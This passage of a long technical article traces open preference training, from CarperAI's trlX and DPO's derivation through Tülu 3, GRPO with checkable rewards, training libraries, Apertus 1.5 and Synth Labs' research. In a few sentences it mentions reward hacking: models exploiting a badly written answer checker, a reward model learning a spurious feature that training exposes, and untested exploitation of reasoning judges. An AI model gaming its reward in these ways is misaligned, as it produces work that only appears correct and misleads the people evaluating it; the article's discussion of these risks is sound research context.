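| Base model's weights | Only from Meta on application, though leaked copies circulated | Public |
| Final weights | Public only as a delta | Public |
| Fine-tuning data | Named datasets from other projects | The project's own data, public |
| Training code | Not public | Public |
| Code documentation | Minimal | Comprehensive |
| Paper | None | Preprint, later peer-reviewed |

StableVicuna also depended on LLaMA's undisclosed pretraining data, while EleutherAI had documented the data used to train Pythia. Comparing StableVicuna with the OpenAssistant model isn't entirely fair to CarperAI, because the OpenAssistant model skipped the hardest stage of training. For people who mainly wanted a good chatbot, a more capable base model was also worth some loss of openness.

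The rating for training code is also somewhat harsh. The Index is right that the only code CarperAI released with the model was the script for applying the delta. But trlX was public, and the model card lists the main PPO settings. Another team could have run a similar PPO stage, although it would have had to train its own reward model and guess how CarperAI had mixed the datasets.

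## What replaced trlX in open preference training?

By January 2024, when work on trlX stopped, most people who wanted to train a model on preferences no longer needed it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) had made reinforcement learning unnecessary for this purpose. Hugging Face had also resumed maintaining TRL, the library CarperAI had forked. Reinforcement learning became popular again a year later, this time with rewards that a program can check, and by then newer libraries handled it better than trlX.

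Nobody seems to have asked trlX's users why they left, so their reasons have to be inferred from what the alternatives offered. Castricato gave a simple reason in February 2024, when he told Interconnects that DPO provides most of the benefit for a small fraction of PPO's compute. He said it takes about as much compute as the ordinary fine-tuning people already did on consumer graphics cards. Lambert agreed that DPO was easy to run with Hugging Face's tools and PPO was much harder.

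### DPO in four steps

DPO and PPO both maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this objective has an exact solution, which a developer can use to train on comparisons directly.

The first step is to write down the best possible policy for a given reward:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
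```

This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy can do better, because for any policy π the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every text the model could write. PPO avoids computing it by approaching π* through trial and error.

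The second step rearranges the formula to give the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)
```

The third step substitutes this into the formula that reward models use, in which a person prefers the chosen answer with probability σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The terms with Z(x) cancel because both answers respond to the same prompt.

The last step replaces π* with the model in training and fits it to the comparisons:

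```
loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ] )
```

This is the loss used to train the reward model at the start of the pipeline, but the score is now β times the log of how many times more likely the model makes an answer than it did before this training, so the language model acts as its own reward model.

Suppose the labeler chose summary B of the beach-date post over summary A, but the reference model gives B a log-probability of −42 and A one of −40, so it is more likely to write A. Before training, π and π_ref are the same, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted preference for B is 50% and the loss is 0.69. After some training, π gives B a log-probability of −40 and A one of −43, so the log ratios are +2 and −3. With β at 0.1, the gap in scores is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the predicted preference for B is 62% and the loss is 0.47.

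Each update makes B more likely and A less likely, in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the model had become less likely to write either summary.

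DPO needs somewhat less memory than PPO, which needed 96 GB in the earlier GPT-J example. DPO uses no reward model, and a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance, as Castricato mentioned. These two changes reduce the total to 72 GB. The larger saving is in time, because DPO generates no text during training, and generation was the slowest part of a trlX step. However, the model learns only from answers already in the dataset and gets no feedback on new answers it would write.

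### DPO against CarperAI's models

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO partly on CarperAI's models. For Reddit summaries, both DPO and PPO started from the GPT-J model that CarperAI had fine-tuned with trlX. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and the PPO summaries 57% of the time. PPO was also more sensitive to the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. At high temperatures, its summaries could be as bad as those of the original GPT-J.

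People also compared the two methods directly and preferred DPO in 58% of 272 responses. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 64%, so DPO's advantage was probably real but may have been small. On the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% of the time when also asked to consider conciseness.

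For dialogue, the team tested a PPO model with about 6 billion parameters, linked from trlX's example page. They could not find a prompt or temperature at which it did better than a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia with no preference training. This is further reason to doubt CarperAI's dialogue results, although the model was public months before the trlX paper and may not be one that CarperAI evaluated in it.

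These experiments used models of no more than 6 billion parameters, and the team had an interest in DPO doing well. But they reported hardly tuning DPO. For a small group, matching PPO without 300 trial runs was already a good reason to switch.

### Zephyr, and the case for ILQL

DPO did not catch on immediately. The paper appeared in May 2023, and the first widely noticed DPO model, Hugging Face's Zephyr-beta, came out that autumn. According to Lambert's 2024 lecture *Aligning open language models*, the Zephyr team trained Mistral 7B, an open-weights model, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The team found that DPO needed an unusually low learning rate, about 0.0000005, which others then adopted. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which a model such as GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part prompts.

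The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit where Lambert works, then used DPO to train Tülu 2, a model with 70 billion parameters that scored 7.89 on MT-Bench. Lambert warns that MT-Bench scores can vary by up to half a point, so Tülu 2 was only just distinguishable from Zephyr, a model a tenth of its size. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 8.09. DPO became the standard without clearly producing better models than reinforcement learning.

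UltraFeedback also changed the source of the feedback, using ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. With about 60,000 samples, the dataset was small enough for a university group to use, and nobody had to recruit labelers. Lambert later estimated that the data budgets open groups could not afford ranged from $100,000 to $1 million.

Castricato thinks that ILQL, trlX's offline method, could have been as successful as DPO. He told Interconnects that if ILQL had appeared a week after ChatGPT, everyone would have used it and built their tools around it. It appeared in mid-2022, when few people outside the laboratories cared about RLHF, and Castricato believes that hardly anyone in open source used it except through trlX. Both methods learn from a fixed dataset and generate no text during training, but ILQL needs a reward for each text, while DPO needs only pairs of answers and a record of which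 one people preferred.

But timing doesn't fully explain why DPO replaced ILQL. ILQL had a chance to spread, since it was already public when ChatGPT came out and many new users were coming to trlX. DPO appeared when interest was high and still went largely unused until someone found the right learning rate and released a good model, Zephyr. ILQL would have needed a model like that too, and it would have been awkward to share because ordinary generation software can't handle ILQL's extra heads. A DPO model is a normal language model, so it works with that software. Castricato also concedes that DPO is simpler. An earlier or later release might have won ILQL more users, but DPO would probably have replaced it once people knew how to train with DPO.

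### Tülu 3

A year after Zephyr, open groups were still relying mostly on UltraFeedback, while Meta had a post-training team of about 200 people, as Lambert wrote in *Tülu 3: The next era in open post-training*. In November 2024, no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. That month, Ai2 published a complete recipe with data, code and the model from each stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, describe four stages, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models:

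1. Data curation. Ai2 collected prompts from public datasets and removed those that overlapped with its tests. It also had GPT-4o write maths problems and precise instructions, using about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people to vary them.
2. SFT on 939,344 prompts, over a third of them mathematical.
3. DPO on 354,192 preferences. The answers came from Ai2's own SFT model and from other models.
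4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is correct. The model practised on mathematics and on instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs".

The recipe excluded ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations, because the people who shared them had not agreed to their use in training. Vicuna's developers had used that data, so it had also influenced StableVicuna.

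Ai2 tested the models after every stage. The scores for the 8-billion-parameter model show what each one contributed:

| Test | SFT | + DPO | + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, with a model as judge) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
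| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 scores | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement after SFT. Of its 4.1-point gain, 1.8 points come from AlpacaEval 2. At 70 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2 contributes more than half of DPO's 3.6 points. Lambert had warned in the Interconnects interview that preference training is very good at imitating a style, and that imitating OpenAI's style wins more comparisons on this test. But style imitation can't explain the gains in mathematics, because those answers are either right or wrong.

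RLVR added little to the average score at this point, raising it by 0.4 points at 8 billion parameters, by nothing at 70 billion and by 1.1 at 405 billion. The largest model gained 7.4 points on MATH, after losing 3.5 during DPO. Ai2's safety score was highest after SFT at all three sizes, so the later stages made the models more capable but slightly less safe by that measure.

The final models beat Meta's own chat versions of Llama 3.1 on average, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8 billion parameters and by 76.2 to 74.1 at 70 billion. Lambert and colleagues also claim to have surpassed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which is true of the larger model, but the smaller one scored below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, which averaged 66.5 on the same tests.

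Publishing everything allowed the recipe to improve. Ai2 reused it for its next model, OLMo 2, and found that prompts mentioning a date cutoff taught the model to invent a cutoff of its own and to begin answers with "As an AI language model". According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2 removed these prompts. Ai2 also had a model solve many of the synthetic maths problems five times and dropped those where no answer appeared in a majority of the attempts. The dataset shrank to 866,138 prompts.

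### Rewards that a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek had trained it largely with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the approach that Tülu 3 had used as a small final step. R1's performance and open weights made this approach the main subject of open post-training research. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, counted 72 papers in the first quarter of 2025 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models, and 386 in the first quarter of 2026.

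DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), simplifies PPO by removing the value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the trainer compares each one's reward with the group's average:

```
A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the trainer then applies PPO's clipped update.

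GRPO gives the same credit to a useful step and a pointless detour in the same correct answer, which PPO's value function is meant to avoid. It also learns nothing from a prompt if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. A common remedy, called dynamic sampling, is to skip such prompts and draw others. Another popular change lets probabilities rise further than they can fall. *WildTrace* (2026), for example, sets the lower clipping limit at 0.2 and the upper one at 0.272. A token with a probability of 0.10 can then reach about 0.127 before clipping stops the increase, which helps unlikely ideas keep appearing in the model's answers.

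With RLVR, GRPO doesn't need most of the models that made PPO so hard to fit into memory. A program replaces the reward model, and GRPO has no value function. Many developers also drop the KL penalty, and with it the reference model. Pan found that TRL sets the penalty to zero by default and that 4 of 13 reports on large open-weights models describe removing it. Dropping the penalty is less risky with a checkable reward than with a learned one, because a correct answer stays correct however far the model has moved from the reference model, though a model can still exploit a badly written checker.

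But GRPO brought back the need to generate text throughout training, which DPO had avoided. It also made the problem worse, because the model often generates eight or more answers per prompt, and each may run to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Moving weights between programs

CarperAI never found an efficient way to send updated weights from its training software to its generation server. Newer libraries make this transfer central to their design. verl, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and OpenRLHF, which is not backed by a company, both leave generation to a specialised program such as vLLM. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), verl can use vLLM or SGLang for generation and FSDP or Megatron-LM for training, while the slime library connects SGLang with Megatron-LM. vLLM and SGLang keep the GPU busy by adding new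 texts to a batch as soon as others finish.

The weights can reach the generation program in two ways. With verl, the same GPUs can alternate between training and generation, and the library rearranges the weights from the training layout to the generation layout. OpenRLHF can instead run vLLM on its own GPUs and send it the new weights directly from the training GPUs after each update. With separate GPUs, generation and training can also run at the same time. Ai2 did this for Tülu 3, and it helps reduce the idle GPU time that Castricato had complained about.

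The drawback is that some of the text then comes from an older version of the policy. Developers usually limit how old it can be, for instance to two updates. Even when the weights are identical, the two programs round their calculations differently, so vLLM may give a token a probability of 0.10 while the trainer calculates 0.12. Over thousands of tokens, such differences can destabilise a run. One correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies the token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 1.2, up to a fixed limit. TRL turns it on automatically when a user generates text with vLLM.

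Pan searched 7,075 discussions from seven libraries and found 48 in which someone reported a training failure. In 12 of these, people blamed this mismatch, more than any other specific cause, and in 23 they described a collapse without giving a cause. These are minimum counts, since many failures are never reported publicly. So the newer libraries have largely solved the copying problem that CarperAI could not solve, but running two programs still causes training failures.

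### What researchers use in 2026

The three best-known libraries now all have more than twice as many GitHub stars as trlX, which has about 4,650. Pan collected these figures in October 2026:

| Library | Stars | Methods from 2025 or later | Share of their code proposals opened by established insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 23,926 | 30 | 1 of 27 |
| TRL | 19,551 | 24 | 13 of 23 |
| OpenRLHF | 10,097 | 9 | 4 of 5 |

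Stars measure interest rather than use, and no comparable count of training runs exists. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) also calls TRL one of the most widely used libraries for post-training, and lists PPO, DPO and GRPO among its methods. Other developers also build on TRL. *AlignTune* (2026) describes one such toolkit, which adds the reward handling and evaluation that TRL users otherwise handle themselves. The paper still mentions trlX as an alternative.

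The last column suggests one reason verl has grown so quickly. About half a dozen people wrote most of trlX, and the project stalled when they moved on. Newcomers proposed the code for nearly all of verl's recent methods, and a large company maintains the library. Libraries can add new methods within days. Pan gives the example of GSPO, a variant of GRPO, which reached TRL three days after publication and verl and OpenRLHF within a week. But only 37 of 1,598 general methods reached any of the seven libraries in the study.

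The companies that train the largest models mostly use software other than TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. None of the 13 reports on open-weights models with at least 100 billion parameters mentions any of the three. Four mention a less popular library from the study, such as NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, and most of the others describe in-house systems. CarperAI designed trlX for companies with a thousand GPUs, but many such companies evidently still prefer to write their own software.

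Many researchers outside these companies start from a complete recipe, which allows work that was not possible with InstructGPT or StableVicuna. *WildTrace* applies SFT, DPO and GRPO to Ai2's Olmo 3, whose developers released every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) runs Ai2's published code unmodified, with 866,138 SFT examples and 378,301 preference pairs. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the released models from successive stages to find when a change appears.

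### Apertus 1.5 and the missing human judgments

The most recent fully open recipe is probably Apertus 1.5. A group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in October 2026 and published the weights, data, code and intermediate models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that accept text, images and audio. Post-training starts with SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on 349,300 checkable tasks and then DPO. The smaller model then gets a short final stage based on a charter, a published statement of the principles it should follow.

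For DPO, the group took prompts from Olmo 3's data and threw away the original answers and labels. Twenty-four models, ranging from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, wrote new answers, and a large Qwen model rated each one from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The group then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, producing 245,898 pairs, which it used only for the 70-billion-parameter model.

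Both models also went through online DPO, which addresses the original method's main weakness. The model being trained generates 8 or 12 answers to each prompt, a smaller Qwen model picks the most and least helpful, and the trainer applies the DPO loss to that pair. The group ran this in its own version of verl. For the larger model, the run took under 12 hours on 144 machines, or 576 GPUs if each machine had four, as in the charter stage.

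Preference training raised the average score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. The smaller model gained 13 points on tests of knowledge. DPO is unlikely to have added that many facts, so the model probably became better at using or presenting facts from its earlier training.

Xu and colleagues admit that fully open models still trail open-weights ones, and their account of the training suggests some reasons. The smaller model's scores were still rising when reinforcement learning stopped. The group also left tool-use tasks out of reinforcement learning because the servers running the tools were too slow. They dropped the charter stage for the larger model after that model got worse at mathematics, and only later traced the problem to inconsistent settings for splitting text into tokens.

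The biggest difference from closed post-training is probably that no person compared any of the answers used for preference training. Apertus has more preference pairs than OpenAI had for its 2020 summaries, but Qwen's judgments determined all of them. The charter stage also uses Qwen to generate suggestions for bringing each answer closer to the charter. The recipe is fully open, but one of its most important parts comes from Qwen, which is not fully open, and Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen's judgments.

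Meta had 1.5 million preference samples for Llama 2, about six times as many as the pairs in Apertus's fixed set. Lambert guessed in early 2024 that Google had around 10 million for Gemini. Open groups had far less to choose from. In his 2024 lecture, Lambert named three main public preference datasets, of which people had labelled only Anthropic's, from 2022. GPT-4 had labelled the other two, UltraFeedback and Nectar.

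It is hard to tell how much this matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 67% of comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries of Reddit posts, about as often as people agreed with each other. But adding one instruction about conciseness changed which method GPT-4 preferred, so the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Closed laboratories also use models as judges, and Anthropic has published research on this since 2022. These laboratories don't disclose how much human feedback they still collect, so outsiders can't measure what an open model loses by going without it.

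## What did Synth Labs carry forward?

Synth Labs, which Louis Castricato co-founded after CarperAI, also got most of its feedback from models. Its first papers dealt with problems that had come up in CarperAI's work, such as how to make good preference data and whose preferences to use. Within about a year it had turned to mathematical reasoning, and by 2026 Castricato was running another company, which builds interactive video-game worlds.

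Metz (2024) reported in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* that Synth Labs grew out of an EleutherAI project by Castricato, Nathan Lile and Stella Biderman. The company announced itself in the last week of February 2024 with seed money from M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It declined to say how much it had raised. Lile became chief executive and Castricato chief technology officer. According to Stewart and Dixit, Lile had been chief of staff at Stability AI, where he led projects for business customers. The third founder, Francis deSouza, had run the biotechnology company Illumina. Biderman, who still ran EleutherAI, was an adviser.

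### An alignment platform for businesses

Castricato described the product to Interconnects as an alignment platform that customers could audit. A customer would state its criteria, and the platform would train a model to meet them, test it and report where it still failed. The customer would then give feedback, and the cycle would repeat. Castricato complained that the existing steps, from safety filters to preference training, were mostly "opaque boxes", and wanted customers to be able to follow every step. His investors Stewart and Dixit saw another advantage, writing that tuning a deployed model with human annotators took weeks to months and could expose private company data to the annotators.

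Synth Labs planned to make its tests as specific as its training. Castricato mentioned the then-recent trouble with Air Canada's chatbot, which he thought no standard benchmark would have revealed beforehand. He believed a business that sells airline tickets through a chatbot should be able to describe what it cares about and have a suitable evaluation built automatically.

He also saw an "extreme discrepancy" between what researchers and companies mean by alignment. A company wants a model that understands its business goals, its culture and the model's own role there, and that won't cause legal trouble or a public relations disaster. Castricato didn't define what researchers mean, but they usually mean, more broadly, that a system does what people intend without harming others. The two meanings can conflict. For example, an airline might be happy with a chatbot that never brings up refunds,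 even if its passengers aren't. A platform that aligns models to a customer's criteria doesn't address this conflict unless the airline's criteria include its passengers' interests.

### Teaching a model to avoid a topic

Synth Labs' first paper fits this business idea closely. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to make a chatbot avoid one topic, the "pink elephant", and discuss another, the "grey elephant", instead. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to British universities. It has no current information about American ones and is instructed not to discuss them, but it praises Stanford when a student brings them up. Forbidding a topic by name can even make a model more likely to talk about it.

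Training a separate model for every forbidden topic would cost too much. The team wanted a single model that would obey whatever rule its operator wrote into the prompt, and built the training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggested 200 everyday subjects, which the team filtered by hand. It then produced about 2,500 pairs of close alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas.
2. Stable Beluga 2, which Castricato had worked on at Stability, wrote conversations that drifted from the permitted topic to the forbidden one. It had to plan each conversation first, because the results were otherwise not fluent or realistic enough.
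3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. The team hid the plan at this stage, since a model that could see it tended to leave the topic in.
4. Automatic filters discarded conversations in which the topic came up too early, was missing from the original reply or survived the revision.

The finished dataset had 162,000 conversations. In each one, the revised reply counts as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, and DPO trains on the pair. The team called this Direct Principle Feedback. It simplifies constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. In that method, a model also criticises and revises its answers, but then ranks new pairs of answers in a separate step. Shengyi Huang's team at Hugging Face trained on revision pairs at about the same time.

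Skipping the ranking saves work and gives developers more control over what a model learns from each pair. Two independent answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy, so a preference for one is ambiguous, whereas a reply and its revision differ mainly in whether they mention Stanford. Castricato told Interconnects that people should design data differently for PPO and DPO. With PPO, a reward model has to learn from the data to tell good answers from bad ones, while with DPO the language model itself has to learn from the data how to change its answers.

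The team trained two OpenHermes models, which other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. This was partly a legal choice, because Meta's licence did not allow the output of a Llama 2 derivative such as Stable Beluga 2 to train other families of models. β was 0.5, five times the value in the earlier DPO example, to keep the models' other behaviour close to the original. The results show how often each model mentioned the forbidden topic:

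| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction had no useful effect on the original OpenHermes models, but training roughly halved the mentions. Castricato and colleagues write that their larger model performs as well as GPT-4. That is reasonable if the margins they report are standard errors, because the gap of two points is then about one and a half times its standard error. GPT-4 also graded the replies. Two of the authors checked 200 of them without knowing which model had written each one. One agreed with GPT-4 on 98.5% and the other on 94.5%.

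The comparison favours the trained models because their training conversations came from the same generator as the test conversations, although the topics differed. GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat were given only the instruction. The team didn't train a model on ranked pairs, so the experiment shows that revision pairs work but not that they work better than ranking. The team also didn't test rules that cover a whole category of subjects or several at once, which real customers would probably want. The authors acknowledge that the method could make censorship easier.

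The team had hoped to compare DPO with ILQL, the offline method from trlX, but could not find settings that worked. The ILQL models either mentioned the forbidden topic or wrote incoherent text. This counts against Castricato's view that ILQL could have been as successful as DPO with better timing, although the team thought a more carefully designed reward might have helped.

Generating the final dataset took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and the prototypes took another 20,000 to 30,000. CarperAI's most compute-intensive timed ILQL run had taken 83 GPU-hours. Replacing human labelers with models therefore required substantial compute, at least while the team was working out how to generate the feedback.

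### Whose preferences?

RLHF normally combines everyone's judgments into one reward model, as though all users had the same preferences. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a test of whether a model can adapt to people who disagree. They created 1,586 imaginary Americans, starting from individual census records and adding personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 filled in some details and rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent.

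The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people around the world. The team kept 3,868 of 8,011, mostly by using GPT-4 to pick out the controversial ones. GPT-4 answered each question without a description of the person asking, then rewrote its answer to suit a particular persona. The method is again Direct Principle Feedback, with a person's values in place of a forbidden topic. The dataset has 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 comparisons in total.

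The team assumed that a persona would always prefer the answer written for it, and a model playing the persona chose that answer 96% of the time. This is weak evidence if GPT-4 played the persona, as it did elsewhere in the project, because it would then have been choosing an answer it had written itself. In a better check, 80 people each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.7 means agreeing on 85% of choices.

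However, the participants were also playing characters, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 and people portray a given character in similar ways, which might reflect shared stereotypes. Asking people who really had these backgrounds would have been a stronger test, and the team admits that synthetic feedback may not match real preferences. Judgments from Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large matched the participants' more closely than GPT-4's did, even though GPT-4 supplied the whole dataset. The team wanted a single model to write and judge the answers so that others could repeat the test under the same conditions.

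In the accompanying benchmark, a judge decides whether an answer suits a persona or still needs revision. Models given no information about the persona succeeded about 5% of the time. They did better with the full profile, and best when they first summarised the parts relevant to the question.

### A judge that gives reasons

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without giving an explanation. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model that writes out its reasoning about two answers and then picks the better one. Duy Phung had trained StableVicuna at CarperAI, and his co-author Rafael Rafailov had led the work on DPO.

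The judge learns from its own assessments. It writes several for a pair of answers whose preferred answer is already known, and DPO then trains it to favour the reasoning that led to right verdicts over the reasoning that led to wrong ones. In one example, a user asked for the names of two animals that live in the ocean. One answer named dolphins and sharks, and the other named three animals in a fuller sentence. An untrained judge preferred the second answer because it was more detailed, while the trained judge's assessment mentioned that the user had asked for two.

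A developer can still use such a judge for PPO. If p is the probability that it prefers a new answer to a fixed reference answer, the reward is:

```
r(new) − r(reference) = log( p / (1 − p) )
```

When p is 80%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. The team usually took a majority vote over 32 assessments. A developer who estimated p from such votes would need to cap the reward, because a unanimous vote makes it infinite. The bigger drawback is the extra computation, since an ordinary reward model processes each answer once and generates no text.

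The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback. On held-out comparisons from that dataset, the reasoning judge was right 73.9% of the time, about the same as an ordinary reward model. It did better on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, with 81.9% against 78.9% for a judge trained to give verdicts without reasoning. The gap was larger in a second experiment, in which the training data covered mathematics, code and logic:

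| Judge | Comparisons like the training data | Reasoning questions in RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | About 94% | Worse than chance |
| Untrained Llama, with reasoning | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Trained Llama, with reasoning | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The ordinary reward model had apparently learned some feature that correlated with correct answers only in the training data, a weakness that RLHF tends to expose.

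The wrong verdicts were essential. Supervised training on the successful assessments alone left accuracy on UltraFeedback at 67.4%, no better than before training. Training only on assessments written by GPT-4 lowered it to 62.6%, perhaps because the smaller model could not reason in GPT-4's style on new questions.

Mahan and colleagues write that their labels match human judgments, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so accuracy on that dataset measures agreement with GPT-4. They also left testing whether a language model could learn to exploit a reasoning judge to later work. Until someone tests that, the RewardBench results are encouraging but don't show that such judges prevent reward over-optimisation.

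### From preferences to mathematics

In early 2025 Synth Labs and its Stanford collaborators published two papers that had little to do with preferences. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that textbooks print finished solutions and leave out the failed attempts. Its example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes only a few sentences, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard approaches that failed, while those who succeeded explored the geometry first.

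A model that learns from such solutions sees the question, the steps and the answer. The authors want it to learn the hidden search as well, which they call the Meta Chain-of-Thought:

```
question → z1 → ... → zK → (solution steps, answer)
```

Each z is a thought that the textbook leaves out, such as a dead end or a decision to go back. To create examples of these thoughts, the authors propose running a search algorithm on a problem and writing out its whole path as text. They would then fine-tune a model on the examples and train it further with reinforcement learning. As evidence that this kind of reasoning helps, they point out that OpenAI's o1 models had their largest lead on the hardest problems, while other models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that o1 searches in the way they describe. The paper is mainly a plan for training such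 a model.

The plan needed problems with checkable answers, and the authors announced a project to collect more than a million. A month later, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) released 251,122 in *Big-Math*. They had started with 643,374 problems from public datasets and kept those with a single correct answer that a program can check and a model can't easily guess.

This ruled out proofs and multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options gets full reward a quarter of the time, so the team rewrote 47,010 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

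The team looked for wrong answer keys by having an 8-billion-parameter Llama try most problems 64 times, about 30 million attempts in total, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama try some of them 5 to 8 times. They kept a problem if either model reached the listed answer at least once. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that this probably removed correct problems that were too hard for Llama, the ones a stronger model would learn most from. About a third of the final problems, 83,215, come from Orca-Math, a set of machine-written school exercises. The dataset is much larger than earlier collections of competition problems, but easier on average than its size and the word "high-quality" might suggest.

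The change of subject was deliberate. In a December 2024 interview in *Founders Feature* (McNulty, 2024), Lile now wanted to build the "leading open science post-training research lab" and described reasoning as a new capability that post-training was unlocking. Nine months earlier, the company had presented itself mainly as a maker of alignment software for businesses. The work on reward models falls between these two aims because it used reasoning to predict preferences, while Big-Math doesn't need preferences.

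Synth Labs released a good deal of its research, though some of it only as papers:

| Work | Date | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Principle Feedback | February 2024 | Models, code and the method for generating data |
| PERSONA | July 2024 | Dataset, and a benchmark under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Generative Reward Models | October 2024 | Paper, including prompts |
| Meta Chain-of-Thought | January 2025 | Paper |
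| Big-Math | February 2025 | Dataset, filtering code and prompts |

SynthLabs, as the company now spells its name, also uses its Big-Math page to offer a separate set of questions with unverified answers. Metz reported in 2024 that some of the company's software would be open source, but there is no clear sign that the alignment platform was ever released, openly or as a product.

### The founders in 2026

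Castricato has moved to world models, which predict how an environment changes when someone acts in it. According to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, he gave up his doctorate at Brown and started a company called Overworld in 2025. He said that the field had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research" and that only applications remained. He was promoting an alternative to language models at the time, and researchers were still proposing hundreds of new reinforcement learning methods for them, although he might count those as applications.

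Overworld is a small company in Rhode Island, and GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system* names Castricato as its co-founder and chief executive. In January 2026, the company released an experimental model that generates a playable world on the user's own computer (Overworld, 2026). Pulse 2.0's *Overworld* reported $4.5 million in early funding from a round led by Kindred Ventures. The company was previously called Wayfarer Labs, and its Hugging Face page under that name lists Shahbuland Matiana and Spencer Frazier as members. Both had worked with Castricato on CARP, the model that judged short stories.

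It is unclear whether or when Castricato formally left Synth Labs. The Big-Math paper still listed it as his affiliation in February 2025, and the Associated Press story does not mention the company.

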